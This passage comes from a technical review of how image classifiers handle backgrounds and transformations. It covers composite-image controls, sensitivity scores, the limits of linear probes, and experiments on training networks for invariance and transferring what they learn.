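Bersch and colleagues ranked backgrounds from closely related to unrelated. For each of 35 models, they fitted a separate regression to estimate how accuracy changes with rank, adding controls for other measured properties in stages.

Adjusting for the object's position and size hardly changed the decline in accuracy. After further adjustments for background and cut-out, all 35 models still showed a decline that chance would not easily explain.

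The researchers analysed edges separately because they had to rebuild the images to measure them. For 30,000 composites made from 3,000 cut-outs, they measured how abruptly brightness and colour changed across the object's outline, compared with the same part of the background without the object. If stronger edges on unrelated backgrounds were causing the decline, allowing for these measurements should have made the decline shrink. For the typical model, it barely changed, going from 0.585 percentage points per 100 ranks to 0.583.

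This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that visible outlines cause the effect. However, regression can adjust only for measured variables. A dog lit by a low sun may look wrong in a dim kitchen even if the brightness along its outline matches, and unrelated scenes may well produce more such mismatches. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate how well an object and a scene match visually from how closely they are related in meaning.

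The adjustment also applies only to the slope. If pasting lowers scores by 10 points on every background, the slope stays the same and the regression does not show the drop. Bersch and colleagues therefore warn against counting the gap between original photographs and composites as part of the decline.

### Pasting the object back where it came from

Li used a more direct control, the compositing check. It works somewhat like a placebo, because the object goes through the pasting procedure but ends up where it started. For each of 800 objects, Li prepared two images:

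1. The original image shows the object in its own surroundings.
2. For the check image, the program crops and resizes those surroundings as it would any other background, then blends the object back over them through its mask.

Each classifier labels both sets of 800. If its number of correct answers differs between the two by more than 8 (1 percentage point), Li leaves it out of the main tests on that set of photographs. Li decided in advance that the tests needed at least 10 remaining classifiers.

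Li had set aside 20 classifiers for measuring the result. Of these, 18 passed on the first set of photographs, 14 passed on a second set of new photographs, and all 20 passed on a third set that Li drew later.

Unexpectedly, both classifiers excluded on the first set had gained correct answers after the pasting, as had four of the six excluded on the second. Averaged over all 20 classifiers, pasting added about 1.5 correct answers out of 800 on the first set and 2.2 on the second. Pasting therefore did not make the pictures harder in general.

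The check is gentler than it sounds. The surroundings layer is the photograph itself, with the object still in it, so the program blends two nearly identical pictures. Where the object layer and the background layer have the same pixel value p, the blending formula gives

m × p + (1 − m) × p = p,

whatever the mask value m. A mask that cuts off a dog's tail would do no harm here, because the tail is still present in the layer below. A fringe of grass would land on the same grass. The light and the shadow match too. The check can therefore reveal a classifier that reacts to the extra resizing and blending, but it says almost nothing about bad masks or about how a seam looks against a foreign scene. Li's edits to the mask and the comparison between composites have to deal with those.

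### What a net count hides

The rule looks at the difference between two totals, so gains and losses cancel. Li's counts for individual classifiers show how much this can conceal:

| Classifier and image set | Right answers lost | Right answers gained | Net change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoolFormer-S24, first | 15 | 22 | +7 | Kept |
| Wide ResNet-50-2, first | 4 | 13 | +9 | Excluded |
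| CAFormer-S36, first | 7 | 18 | +11 | Excluded |
| CAFormer-S36, second | 9 | 9 | 0 | Kept |

On the first set, PoolFormer-S24 passed even though pasting changed whether it was right on 37 images, while Wide ResNet-50-2 failed with only 17 such changes. On the second set, CAFormer-S36 had a perfect net score even though pasting switched 18 of its answers between right and wrong.

The net count is still worth checking, because Li's result is a difference between average accuracies, and changes that cancel out don't affect an average. But if pasting helps with cats and hurts with trucks, for example, the total over all objects may stay the same while a comparison that depends heavily on trucks changes.

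A classifier that often changes its answers can also fail by chance, without any consistent bias, and may pass on the next set of photographs. If each of PoolFormer-S24's 37 changes had been equally likely to go either way, the net change would have exceeded 8 about 19% of the time. Chance probably explains some of the variation in the number of exclusions, which was two, six and none.

### What excluding classifiers does to the result

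Excluding classifiers narrows the claim. Li's main figure for new photographs, a loss of 6.6 points on the hard combinations, describes only the 14 classifiers whose totals hardly changed on those photographs. The figure is hard to apply to other classifiers because nobody can tell whether one belongs to this group without running the check, and CAFormer-S36 belonged to it on one of the two sets but not the other.

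The exclusions on the second set were also uneven. All six excluded classifiers had middling accuracy on ImageNet, between about 74% and 82%, so the weakest and strongest classifiers stayed in.

A more serious worry is that classifiers that react to pasting may also react more strongly to backgrounds. Excluding those classifiers would then make the background effect look smaller than it is. There is some sign of this in Li's figures, where the six excluded classifiers lost an average of 7.8 points on the hard combinations and the 14 that remained lost 6.6. The average loss across all 20 was 6.9 points, so the exclusions made little difference in this case.

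## Measuring how much a representation ignores

With a sound set of composites, a researcher can ask three questions about a feature such as the object's position:

- How far does the representation move when only the position changes? The sensitivity score measures this.
- Can a simple readout recover the position from the representation? The accuracy of a linear probe measures this, which is called the feature's decodability.
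- Does the network get more answers wrong when the position changes? The fall in accuracy measures this, and it shows how much the network relies on position.

The answers can differ sharply, even for one feature in one network.

### The sensitivity score

Speicher and colleagues generate pairs of composites, x₁ = b(t₁(o)) and x₂ = b(t₂(o)). Both images in a pair have the same object o and the same background b, and the program draws the transformations t₁ and t₂ separately. The score is

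sens = (average of ‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖) / C.

Here g(x) is the representation of x, and ‖ ‖ is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two lists of numbers. C is the average distance between the representations of two composites drawn without restriction, which usually differ in object, background and transformation. Speicher and colleagues estimate each average from 10,000 pairs. Even if the standard deviation of the distances were as large as their mean, the sampling error of each average would be only about 1%.

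For shifts, the numerator might compare a sock on a hillside with the same sock elsewhere on the same hillside, while C might compare that sock with a banana beside a lake. A score of 0 means shifting the object did not change the representation in any sampled pair. A score near 1 means moving the sock changes the representation about as much as replacing the whole picture. Apart from sampling error, the score cannot exceed 1, because random pairs differ in their transformations too.

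*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) explains why a distance needs a divisor like C. Suppose someone multiplies every number in a representation by 10 and divides the output layer's weights by 10. The network still gives exactly the same answers. All the distances become ten times as large, but dividing by C cancels the increase.

Kvinge and colleagues use a similar ratio, based on the distance between each transformed copy and the average of all the copies. Their measure works only for transformations that form a mathematical group, such as rotations in steps of 45 degrees, and cannot be applied to a change of background. The sensitivity score needs only a program that can produce the pairs.

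### Reading a feature with a linear probe

To measure decodability, the researcher trains a linear probe to predict the feature, such as which quarter of the picture contains the object. The researcher must then compare the probe's accuracy on new composites with two baselines.

A probe's accuracy can be compared with two baselines. One is chance, which is 25% for four equally common answers. The other is the accuracy of the same kind of probe on an untrained network, because layers with random weights scramble a picture without erasing everything in it. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) measured this second baseline on Trifeature, a set of artificial pictures whose shape, texture and colour can vary independently. A probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet identified the colour perfectly, where guessing would have been right one time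 in seven.

They then trained networks to recognise one of the three features. Probes usually read the other two less accurately than in the untrained network, but still better than chance. A researcher who compared the result only with chance might conclude that the network had learned these features, when training had removed some of the information about them. The trained and untrained networks also have to be probed at the same layer, since accuracy fell towards the later layers even in the untrained AlexNet.

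*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, describes a stricter test. The researcher fits the probe on ordinary inputs, then applies it without refitting to deliberately altered inputs. With composites, a researcher could fit a probe for position on one set of backgrounds and test it on another. A probe that relied on a coincidental link between position and background would then fail.

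### Changing a feature and checking the answers

We can measure reliance without looking inside the network. If a classifier is right for 90% of objects in the centre of the picture and for 70% of the same objects near the edge, on the same backgrounds, the change of position has lowered its accuracy by 20 percentage points. Li made this kind of measurement by comparing the same trucks on sea and on grass.

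The fall in accuracy does not capture changes in the representation that are too small to change the answer, or changes from one wrong answer to another. It also differs from cue preference. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines cue preference as which cue determines the network's answer when two cues point to different labels. A picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin tests preference. A network may label that picture "elephant" and still need the outline to recognise ordinary cats.

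A feature can be easy to decode without affecting a network's answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the patches that contained objects influenced the answer, although probes decoded the count from them poorly. In the final layer, a probe could decode the count from those patches, but they no longer influenced the answer. A plausible explanation is that the network had by then copied the count into a separate summary slot, which it uses to produce its answer.

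### A case where the measurements disagree

Suppose each picture shows a cat or a truck, with a small sock or banana pasted into a corner. Let c be +1 for a cat and −1 for a truck, and let o now be +1 for a sock and −1 for a banana, all at random. Suppose also that the representation has only two numbers:

(10c, 0.5o).

To find the score for o, we keep the photograph fixed and choose the pasted object at random twice. Half the time the two choices match and the distance is 0. Otherwise the second number is 0.5 for one choice and −0.5 for the other, so the distance is 1. The average distance is 0.5.

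To find C, we draw both features twice. The distance is then 0, 1, 20 or √401 ≈ 20.02, each equally often, so C is about 10.26. The score is 0.5 / 10.26, or about 0.05, which makes the representation look almost invariant to the pasted object. Yet a linear probe can identify the object every time, because the representation's second number is positive for a sock and negative for a banana.

Neither result shows whether the network uses the object. If the output layer uses only the first number, swapping the sock for a banana never changes the answer. But if the output layer multiplies the second number by 100 and adds it to the first, the total is 10c + 50o, which always has the same sign as o, so swapping the object changes every answer.

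The opposite disagreement is also possible. The representation (c, c·o) has a high score for o, and the product of its two numbers is always o. But neither number alone is correlated with o, so a linear probe fitted in the usual way ends up with zero weights and performs at chance.

| Representation | What decides the answer | Score for o | Probe accuracy for o | Answers changed by swapping the object |
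|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10c, 0.5o) | First number | 0.05 | 100% | 0% |
| (10c, 0.5o) | First number + 100 × second | 0.05 | 100% | 100% |
| (c, c·o) | First number | 0.59 | 50% | 0% |

A feature with a low score is therefore small relative to the others, but it can still be present. Small features are easier to obscure, however. If other properties of the picture shifted each number at random with a standard deviation of 0.5, a probe on (10c, 0.5o) would identify the pasted object only 84% of the time, but would still practically always tell cats from trucks.

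Trained networks can rely on features that account for little of the variance in their representations. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits. Each network had one output for the value of a single digit and another for whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both tasks perfectly. But in the layer before the output, the easy feature (the single digit) accounted for much more of the variance than the hard one, and a plot of the two directions with the most variance showed only the easy feature.

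The researchers then changed the representation directly by adding or subtracting multiples of the difference between its average pattern when the hard feature was present and when it was absent. This reversed the network's answers about the hard feature, which shows that the network was using this small feature. Its answers about the easy feature stayed the same unless the change was extremely large.

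The variance a feature takes up can also depend on things that have little to do with its usefulness. Lampinen and colleagues found that features rarer in the training data took up less variance. When networks had to report an object's colour, shape and texture, colour took up the most variance at the final pooling layer of plain convolutional networks, while shape took up the most in ResNets.

### What else moves the score

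C depends on how varied the dataset is. If the researcher removes all the trucks in the example above, the representation becomes (10, 0.5o). C then falls from 10.26 to 0.5 and the score for o rises from 0.05 to 1, although the network has not changed.

For this reason, scores from different datasets are not directly comparable. Speicher and colleagues calculate C separately for each dataset, so C may account for part of the rise in their networks' average score for the trained transformation, from 0.14 on composites to 0.37 on CIFAR-10 photographs. Comparing two networks on the same dataset is safer.

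Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023) found in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* that the choice of data also affects measures of single units. The pattern of invariance inside a network changed with the dataset and the transformation, but hardly changed when they retrained the network from different random weights.

A score can also fall because C has grown. Kvinge and colleagues compared ordinary convolutional networks with networks designed for rotation, using handwritten digits turned in steps of 45 degrees. By cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two lists of numbers, the rotation networks kept the turned copies of a digit closer together. But the ordinary networks looked more invariant after normalisation, apparently because they placed different digits farther apart. With straight-line distance, the rotation networks looked more invariant even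 after normalisation. Reporting the numerator and C separately would show which had changed.

*Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson and Gouk, 2021) uses both cosine similarity and Mahalanobis distance, which divides the difference in each direction by the data's spread in that direction. This division would turn (10c, 0.5o) into (c, o) and raise the score for the pasted object from 0.05 to 0.59. However, it also magnifies directions with little spread that contain only noise.

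Their results show why this kind of measurement also needs an untrained baseline. Blurring the input moved the representation by 65.8 in a network trained with a standard mix of altered images, including blurred ones, but by only 49.2 in an untrained network. Cosine similarity gave the same ranking. Without the baseline, one might have assumed that training with blur had made the network less sensitive to it.

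### Where a linear probe goes wrong

Features stored like c·o are a practical problem because a network can build the same nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, Lampinen and colleagues note that a network can compute "exactly one of X and Y is true" as "at least one, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". The two methods produce different patterns in the representation. The researchers therefore measured how much variance every combination of the relevant inputs explained. As *Representation biases* (2025) points out, this requires knowing all the possible patterns in advance, which is rarely practical outside artificial tasks.

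A more flexible probe can find nonlinear features, but it may also find features that are not there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise.

Even a linear probe can use information that the network does not. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens when a probe predicts a continuous quantity, such as an angle. Split the representation into uncorrelated directions. The probe's weight on a direction is

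w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance of that direction with the quantity, σ² is the direction's variance, n is the number of examples and λ is an optional penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, the weight is cov/σ². If a direction hardly varies, σ² is tiny, so even a small accidental covariance can produce an enormous weight.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, a language model, with probes that predicted people's birth years. The probe without a penalty fitted the data best. To see whether the model used the direction a probe had found, they copied the value along that direction from one person's representation to another's and checked whether the model's answer moved towards the first person's decade. With the unpenalized probe, the error in the answers was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. With a suitably penalized probe, the error was 7.1, and that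 probe also predicted birth years better for people left out of the fitting. Testing on left-out data does not always expose a misleading probe, though. In a small transformer, the probe without a penalty predicted left-out data better, yet interventions based on it had almost no effect.

The researchers chose that penalty because it worked best in interventions, so adding a penalty does not guarantee that a probe will find a direction the model uses. The formula does not cover probes that predict categories, but *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap for a probe that separates true statements from false ones. Switching off the internal features most closely aligned with the probe changed the model's behaviour about a third as often as switching off features chosen partly by how active they were.

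The small direction in (10c, 0.5o) held a real feature, but the small directions in the Llama experiment mostly had no effect on the answer. Neither a direction's size nor a probe's accuracy is enough to tell these cases apart, so the researcher has to change the representation or the picture and see how the output responds.

### Letting another network choose the changes

Composites can test only the changes their maker thought of. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) use a reference network to determine which changes count as irrelevant. They start with an image of random pixels and adjust it until the reference network gives it almost the same representation as a given photograph. They then measure how similarly a second network represents the two images.

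Nanda and colleagues tried this with two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. On a standard measure, the networks' representations of ordinary photographs had a similarity of 0.97 out of a maximum of 1. On the specially made images, the similarity was about 0.6. The two networks therefore represented photographs similarly but ignored partly different things. When the researchers also adjusted the images to look as different as possible to the second network, the similarity fell below 0.1.

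The method measures how much one network shares another's invariances, but it does not identify the features that either network ignores. Testing whether a network ignores a particular feature, such as position, still requires composite images.

### Comparing a rotation with a blur

Suppose a network scores 0.3 for rotation and 0.1 for blur. These scores don't show that the network ignores blur better, since the rotations may have been up to 360 degrees and the blur mild. A wider range of blur would probably have raised the blur score, and the two ranges can't be matched because degrees and blur widths have no common unit.

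The score also depends on how likely a transformation is to change the image. Speicher and colleagues flip an object half the time, so half of their pairs for the flip test consist of two identical images with a distance of 0. Pairs made with random rotations are almost never identical. A flip can therefore get a lower score than a rotation even if it moves the representation just as far when the two images differ.

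Measures of reliance have the same problem. If distorting shapes lowers a network's accuracy more than blurring textures does, the network may rely more on shape, or the distortion may have damaged the images more. In July 2026, Jiang and colleagues proposed a scale for measuring this damage without using the networks under test.

They describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements of detail in different parts of the picture, and use unaltered images to find the combinations of measurements that best separate 16 categories. They then calculate J, the scatter between categories divided by the scatter within them. Their Semantic Degradation Index is

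SDI = 1 − J(altered) / J(unaltered).

An index of 0 means the categories are as separable as before, and a higher value means more damage. Jiang and colleagues blurred images and bent their shapes with a grid distortion, each at many strengths, and compared classifiers' accuracy at similar values of the index. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from the grid distortion, which suggests that they relied more on texture than on shape. An earlier study by Burgert and colleagues, which did not match the amount of damage, had reached the opposite conclusion.

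The matching may not explain the whole reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also changed how shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues had shuffled patches of the picture, while Jiang and colleagues used the grid distortion. In their preliminary test, with one setting of each alteration and no matching, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blur than from the grid distortion. Matching made the result consistent across all five, but the new way of disrupting shape may account for much of the difference.

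The index also depends on its hand-designed measurements. These record where each detail lies in the picture, so a large shift or rotation would probably count as heavy damage even if a person could still easily recognise the object. Jiang and colleagues found broadly similar trends with three other measures of how separable the categories were, but they acknowledge that their conclusions hold only for the alterations, networks, images and measurements they used.

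A simpler option is to compare different networks on the same transformation, using the same strengths and composites. This can show whether training on rotated objects made a network less sensitive to rotation, though not whether the network is more sensitive to rotation than to blur.

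## Training networks to ignore chosen transformations

A classifier trained on rotated objects should learn a representation that responds less to rotation. Speicher and colleagues used Transforms-2D to measure how much this helps in reusing the representation for a new task, and whether it helps more than a larger training set or a different network design.

### Pairs of networks

Each run starts from a target task made of 30 objects and three randomly chosen transformation types, such as rotation, blur and posterizing. Two networks then train on another set of 30 objects. One sees them under the target task's transformation types, and the other sees them under three different types, such as shifting, resizing and colour inversion. The training is otherwise the same.

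Next, the researchers freeze both networks and train a new linear output layer on each to tell the 30 target objects apart. They repeat the procedure 10 times with new draws of objects and transformation types, so that the result doesn't depend on one combination.

Both networks reached nearly 100% accuracy on their own training tasks, so training accuracy did not predict which would do better on the target task. The network trained with matching transformations was clearly more accurate on that task in every comparison. Training the new output layer on transformed target objects did not make up for the mismatch in the other network. A linear layer can only reweight the numbers it receives. If rotating a sock scatters its representations among those of the other objects, no choice of weights will separate them all.

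To compare this effect with others, Speicher and colleagues trained more pairs and varied one factor at a time:

- **Sample count:** 1,000, 10,000, 50,000, 100,000 or 500,000 training images.
- **Architecture:** ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11, which are convolutional networks, or a vision transformer.
- **Class overlap:** none of the target objects, 10 of them, all 30, or all 30 plus 30 more.

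Comparing the two networks within a pair shows the effect of matching the transformations, and comparing across pairs shows the effect of the other factor. Matching mattered more than sample count or architecture. Class overlap made about as much difference as matching, but only among the mismatched networks. The worst network trained with matching transformations still beat the best one trained with mismatched transformations, so 1,000 images with the right transformations, or about 33 per object, were more useful than 500,000 with the wrong ones.

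The researchers compared the average gap from matching with the full range, from worst to best, for each other factor, so their summary did not favour matching. But the design favours it in two ways. The mismatched network shares none of its three transformation types with the target, which is an extreme case. Extra composites also add little variety, because even a set of 500,000 shows the same 30 cut-outs under the same unhelpful transformations.

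### The same test on photographs

The CIFAR experiments are a useful check because photographs add variety. Speicher and colleagues trained networks on half the classes of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, applying the transformations to whole photographs, and transferred the representations to the other half. Matched networks again performed better, usually by 10 to 20 percentage points.

This time the number of photographs mattered at least as much. A mismatched network trained on 4,500 photographs per class did better than a matched one trained on 200, but not better than a matched one trained on 1,000. The researchers estimate that on CIFAR-10 it takes roughly 20 times more samples to make up for mismatched transformations, though those two comparisons alone would allow any factor between 4.5 and 22.5.

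They suggest that extra photographs help partly by teaching invariance. Pictures of cars differ in model, colour, camera angle and background, so a network trained on more of them learns to ignore more of these differences. If so, adding photographs in CIFAR also increases invariance, and the experiment cannot fully separate the two effects.

Freezing the representation also makes a mismatch look more harmful than it often is, because a developer with enough data can retrain the whole network. Speicher and colleagues tried this after fitting the output layer. With 200 target composites, about seven per object, the matched networks still did clearly better. The gap shrank with 2,000 composites, and it also shrank on CIFAR when retraining used 10% of the training data instead of 1%. The matched networks never did worse than the mismatched ones. The right invariances therefore help most when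 labelled images are scarce.

### Ignoring too much and too little

A developer rarely knows exactly which transformations a later task will contain. To study partial matches between the transformations in training and those in the task, Speicher and colleagues built eight nested sets of transformation types. The first has one type, and each later set adds one more. They trained a network on each set and tested each network on all eight target tasks, which gives 64 combinations.

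When the training set included every type in the target task, accuracy was close to 100%, regardless of how many extra types the network had learned to ignore. Accuracy fell as more of the required types were missing. VGG-11, DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer showed the same pattern as ResNet-18.

For these tasks, a developer who is unsure should train on too many transformations rather than too few. But with scores so close to 100%, a small drop caused by extra invariance would be hard to detect. The objects also differ in many ways, so the classifier can do without any one of those differences. A sock and a banana still look different after a change of hue, but sorting ripe bananas from unripe ones requires hue. Speicher and colleagues therefore limit their claim to extra invariances that do not conflict with the target task.

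Ericsson and Gouk had already found such conflicts in ordinary vision tasks. They trained three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet photographs using self-supervised learning, in which each network learned, without labels, to give altered copies of the same photograph similar representations. The "Spatial" network was trained with crops and horizontal flips, the "Appearance" network with colour changes, greyscale and blur, and the "Default" network with all of these. They then froze the networks and fitted linear readouts for other tasks.

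| Later task | Spatial | Appearance | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classes (accuracy) | 92% | 84% | 96% |
| Flower species (accuracy) | 74% | 20% | 83% |
| Facial landmarks, 300W (R²) | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Body pose (R²) | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

R² is the share of the variation in the positions that the readout predicts, so higher is better. The Default network did best on the two recognition tasks, as the nested sets would suggest. It did much worse than the Appearance network on the facial landmarks in 300W, although it had trained with all the same transformations and more. Its additional crops and flips probably taught it to ignore position, and locating landmarks requires information about position. Body pose also depends on position, but the Default network did slightly better on that task, so tasks that look alike can have different requirements.

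Video models have a similar problem. A video of something being moved left, played backwards, looks like a video of it being moved right. *SEVERE++*, a 2025 study of video representations, attributes one model's difficulty with such actions to its learned invariance to time reversal.

### Does the ignoring carry over to new images?

Speicher and colleagues suspected that invariance is so useful because it carries over to different images better than other learned features do. To test this, they trained a separate ResNet-18 for each of the 18 transformation types. They then measured each network's sensitivity to its own type and to the other 17. A sensitivity score of 0 means that a transformation leaves the network's representation unchanged. As a baseline, they trained networks on untransformed objects.

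The experiments used new objects, random patterns and CIFAR photographs in addition to the training objects. A random pattern is a square of coloured noise pasted onto more noise, and each class has its own square. The table gives average scores with one standard deviation.

| Test images | Trained transformation | Other transformations | Network trained without transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
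| Training objects | 0.14 ± 0.07 | 0.40 ± 0.15 | 0.39 ± 0.15 |
| New objects | 0.15 ± 0.07 | 0.39 ± 0.14 | 0.42 ± 0.15 |
| Random patterns | 0.57 ± 0.16 | 0.69 ± 0.15 | 0.68 ± 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 ± 0.21 | 0.50 ± 0.20 | 0.44 ± 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.35 ± 0.18 | 0.49 ± 0.18 | 0.45 ± 0.19 |

The scores for new objects are almost the same as those for training objects. A network that had learned to ignore the rotation of 30 objects also largely ignored the rotation of 30 others. This is good evidence that it had not just memorized rotated views, although the new objects appeared on the same nature photographs as the training objects.

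The evidence is weaker for images that look less like the training set. On CIFAR-10, the gap between trained and other transformations is 0.13, and Speicher and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.2 over 10 runs. If the two sets of scores were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.09, which is too large to rule out chance. Compared with networks trained without transformations, the gap is only 0.07.

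That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because some transformations move the representation more than others in any network, and comparing the networks one transformation at a time would remove this part of the spread. The CIFAR-10 gaps for the other architectures are in the same direction, at 0.16 for VGG-11, 0.08 for DenseNet-121 and 0.12 for the vision transformer. Some invariance therefore seems to carry over to photographs, but much less clearly than to new cut-outs.

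The researchers also ran the reverse test, on networks trained only on random patterns. On CIFAR-10, these networks scored 0.39 for their trained transformation, close to the 0.37 of the networks trained on objects. On Transforms-2D objects, they scored 0.24 for their trained transformation and 0.33 for others. A network can therefore learn some invariance from images without recognisable objects. Random patterns have no pose to vary, so this can only work for transformations that a program can apply to any pixels.

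Even the networks trained on random patterns did poorly on new ones, with their score rising from 0.12 on familiar patterns to 0.44. This may be because one square of noise has too little in common with another, whereas a new cut-out shares edges and curves with the old ones.

Training a network to ignore one transformation can also make it less sensitive to another. Networks trained on rotation or shear became less sensitive to flips, but training on flips did not make networks ignore rotation or shear. Training on hue changes made networks less sensitive to conversion to grey, and vice versa.

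Ericsson and Gouk also found that training a network to ignore some transformations made it less sensitive to others in the same family. Their Spatial network was trained with only crops and flips, but the average cosine similarity between its representations of an image and a rotated copy was 0.70 out of a maximum of 1. The figure was 0.09 for the Appearance network and 0.07 for an untrained one.

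They also tested the networks on real changes of viewpoint and lighting. On pictures of objects taken from different sides, the Spatial network's similarity was 0.88, compared with 0.64 for the Appearance network and 0.48 for an untrained network. On textured materials under light of different colours, the Appearance network scored 0.99 and the Spatial network 0.78, barely above the untrained network's 0.73. So training with simple edits to flat images gives some invariance to these real changes.

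The networks that best ignored spatial changes responded more to colour, and vice versa. When the hue of an image changed, the Spatial network's similarity was 0.42, lower than the untrained network's 0.60. The Spatial network had not been trained to ignore colour, and had apparently come to depend on it. The exception was a spotlight moving around an object, where the Spatial network was the more invariant of the two, at 0.90 against 0.79. A moving spotlight leaves different parts of the object in the dark, which may resemble cropping more than a change of colour.

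### When classes share a transformation but not the examples

In these experiments, every training class had many transformed images. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested what happens when some classes have very few. They used Kuzushiji-49, a dataset of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes, and removed images until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5. In one version they rotated every image by a random angle, in another they varied the background brightness, and in a third they thickened or thinned the strokes. Each image received a single fixed alteration, so in the rotated version a class with five images showed only five angles.

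A person who had seen thousands of rotated characters would expect rare characters to be rotated too. To test whether the networks generalized in the same way, Zhou and colleagues compared their label probabilities for an image and an altered copy, using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical. For all three alterations, the divergence was higher for smaller classes, so the networks were worse at ignoring rotation in rare characters than in common ones.

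Showing the rare images more often reduced the problem but did not remove it, since repetition adds no new angles. The trend was the same in another version, where every class had the same number of original characters and the larger classes only had more altered copies of them. The problem therefore came mostly from too little variety in the alterations, rather than too few examples of handwriting.

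Zhou and colleagues then trained a second network, without class labels, to imitate the alterations found across the whole dataset, and used it to make extra training images. Accuracy averaged over classes rose from 42.2% to 50.0% for background brightness and from 39.5% to 49.2% for stroke thickness. This suggests that the training data contained enough information to extend the invariance to rare classes, and that ordinary training had failed to use it. The brightness result is less clear. Accuracy reached only 44.2% with extra images made using the true alteration, so the second network must have added some other useful variation too.

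The apparent conflict between these findings and the score of 0.15 for new objects in Transforms-2D may come from differences in what the two studies measured and how they trained their networks. The sensitivity score describes the representation, while Zhou and colleagues measured the output, which also depends on the last layer. If a character has only five examples, that layer may draw a poor boundary for it even if the representation changes little when the image is transformed. A network could also learn a rare character from a handful of fixed views, which was impossible for the objects in Transforms-2D because Speicher and colleagues gave each one about 1,667 transformed images.

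Perin and Deny (2024), in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, removed even less of the training data. They turned handwritten digits to eight evenly spaced angles and left out only the upright images of one digit, such as the 5. The networks classified ordinary test images about as well as training images but did considerably worse on the missing upright digits. This held for a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help.

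Accuracy on the missing view improved as the researchers added more angles. Their theory explains this by treating a very wide network as a method that predicts a label from the labels of similar training images, with the architecture determining what counts as similar. Such a method can fill in a missing view if the neighbouring views are close to it and the other classes are far away. It doesn't learn a general rule that rotated digits keep their labels, so it may mislabel an upside-down 4 that looks more like a 6 than like an upright 4.

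A network's architecture can supply the missing rule. If a convolutional network averages its last features over all positions, a digit that wraps around the image edges produces the same output wherever it sits, and Perin and Deny found no error on unseen shifts. This design doesn't guarantee the same for rotation. They note that their theory holds only for extremely wide networks whose measure of similarity stays fixed during training, so other networks might still learn the rule. The theory still fits the Transforms-2D results, because random angles between 0 and 360 degrees leave few gaps between the rotations seen in training.

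Flat rotation may also be an easy case. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments*, a 2025 paper, describes pairs of identical networks that compare two views of a figure made of blocks. When the figure turned in depth, the networks were almost always right about familiar figures, even from new angles, but did no better than chance on new ones. They could do the task when the figure turned only within the picture plane. The training sets were small, with 2,048 pairs for rotation in depth, so more data might change the result. Still, the good scores on new objects in Transforms-2D, where all rotation is flat, may not extend to rotation in depth.

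Networks also learn to ignore some transformations more easily than others when the data aren't photographs. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (October 2026) reports tests on objects described as sets of points in space, including sizes and positions outside the training range. The networks learned to ignore size most easily and position least easily.

### How complete the learned invariance is

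A network may label transformed images correctly without ignoring the transformation internally. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (2023) reports that networks trained on transformed images kept high accuracy under those transformations, although the scores from which they computed their label probabilities still changed considerably. Adding a penalty for these changes reduced the error to the level of networks with the invariance built in.

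Kvinge and colleagues found that, on images unlike the training data, networks built to handle rotation were more invariant to it than networks trained on rotated images. But this difference was small compared with the one between the networks trained on rotated images and networks with random weights.

Missing invariances can also limit large pretrained models. In *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance*, Eikenberry, Liu and Lee (2025) froze DINO, a self-supervised vision transformer, and trained a classifier on its representations of upright photographs from the ten-class STL10 collection. The classifier was 71% accurate on test photographs rotated by arbitrary angles. They then placed a small network between DINO and the classifier and trained it to turn the representation of a rotated photograph into that of the upright one, which raised accuracy to 94%. A similar network raised accuracy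 on photographs with added noise from 58% to 86%.

The classifier never trained on altered photographs, so the gain came from the representation. DINO had evidently kept enough information to recognise a rotated object, but in a form that a classifier trained on upright objects could not use. Eikenberry and colleagues warn that training a simple network separately for rotation and for shifts does not make it ignore both at once.

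With enough varied photographs, developers may not need to choose which transformations a network should ignore. Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024), in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, trained versions of DINOv2 on up to 142 million images. The standard method alters the colours of two crops from a photograph independently and trains the network to represent them similarly, which trains it to ignore colour. In one variant, the researchers altered both crops in the same way, which kept the variety but no longer trained the network to ignore colour. The standard version was more accurate on ImageNet, but both scored well above 80%. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that the added variety matters more than training the network to ignore the alterations.

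However, the variant became almost as invariant without the push. The average similarity between representations of altered copies fell only from 0.69 to 0.64, so the result is only weak evidence about how useful invariance is. It is consistent with the CIFAR experiments, in which more photographs could partly replace the right transformations.

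## What happens to an object that is visible but irrelevant

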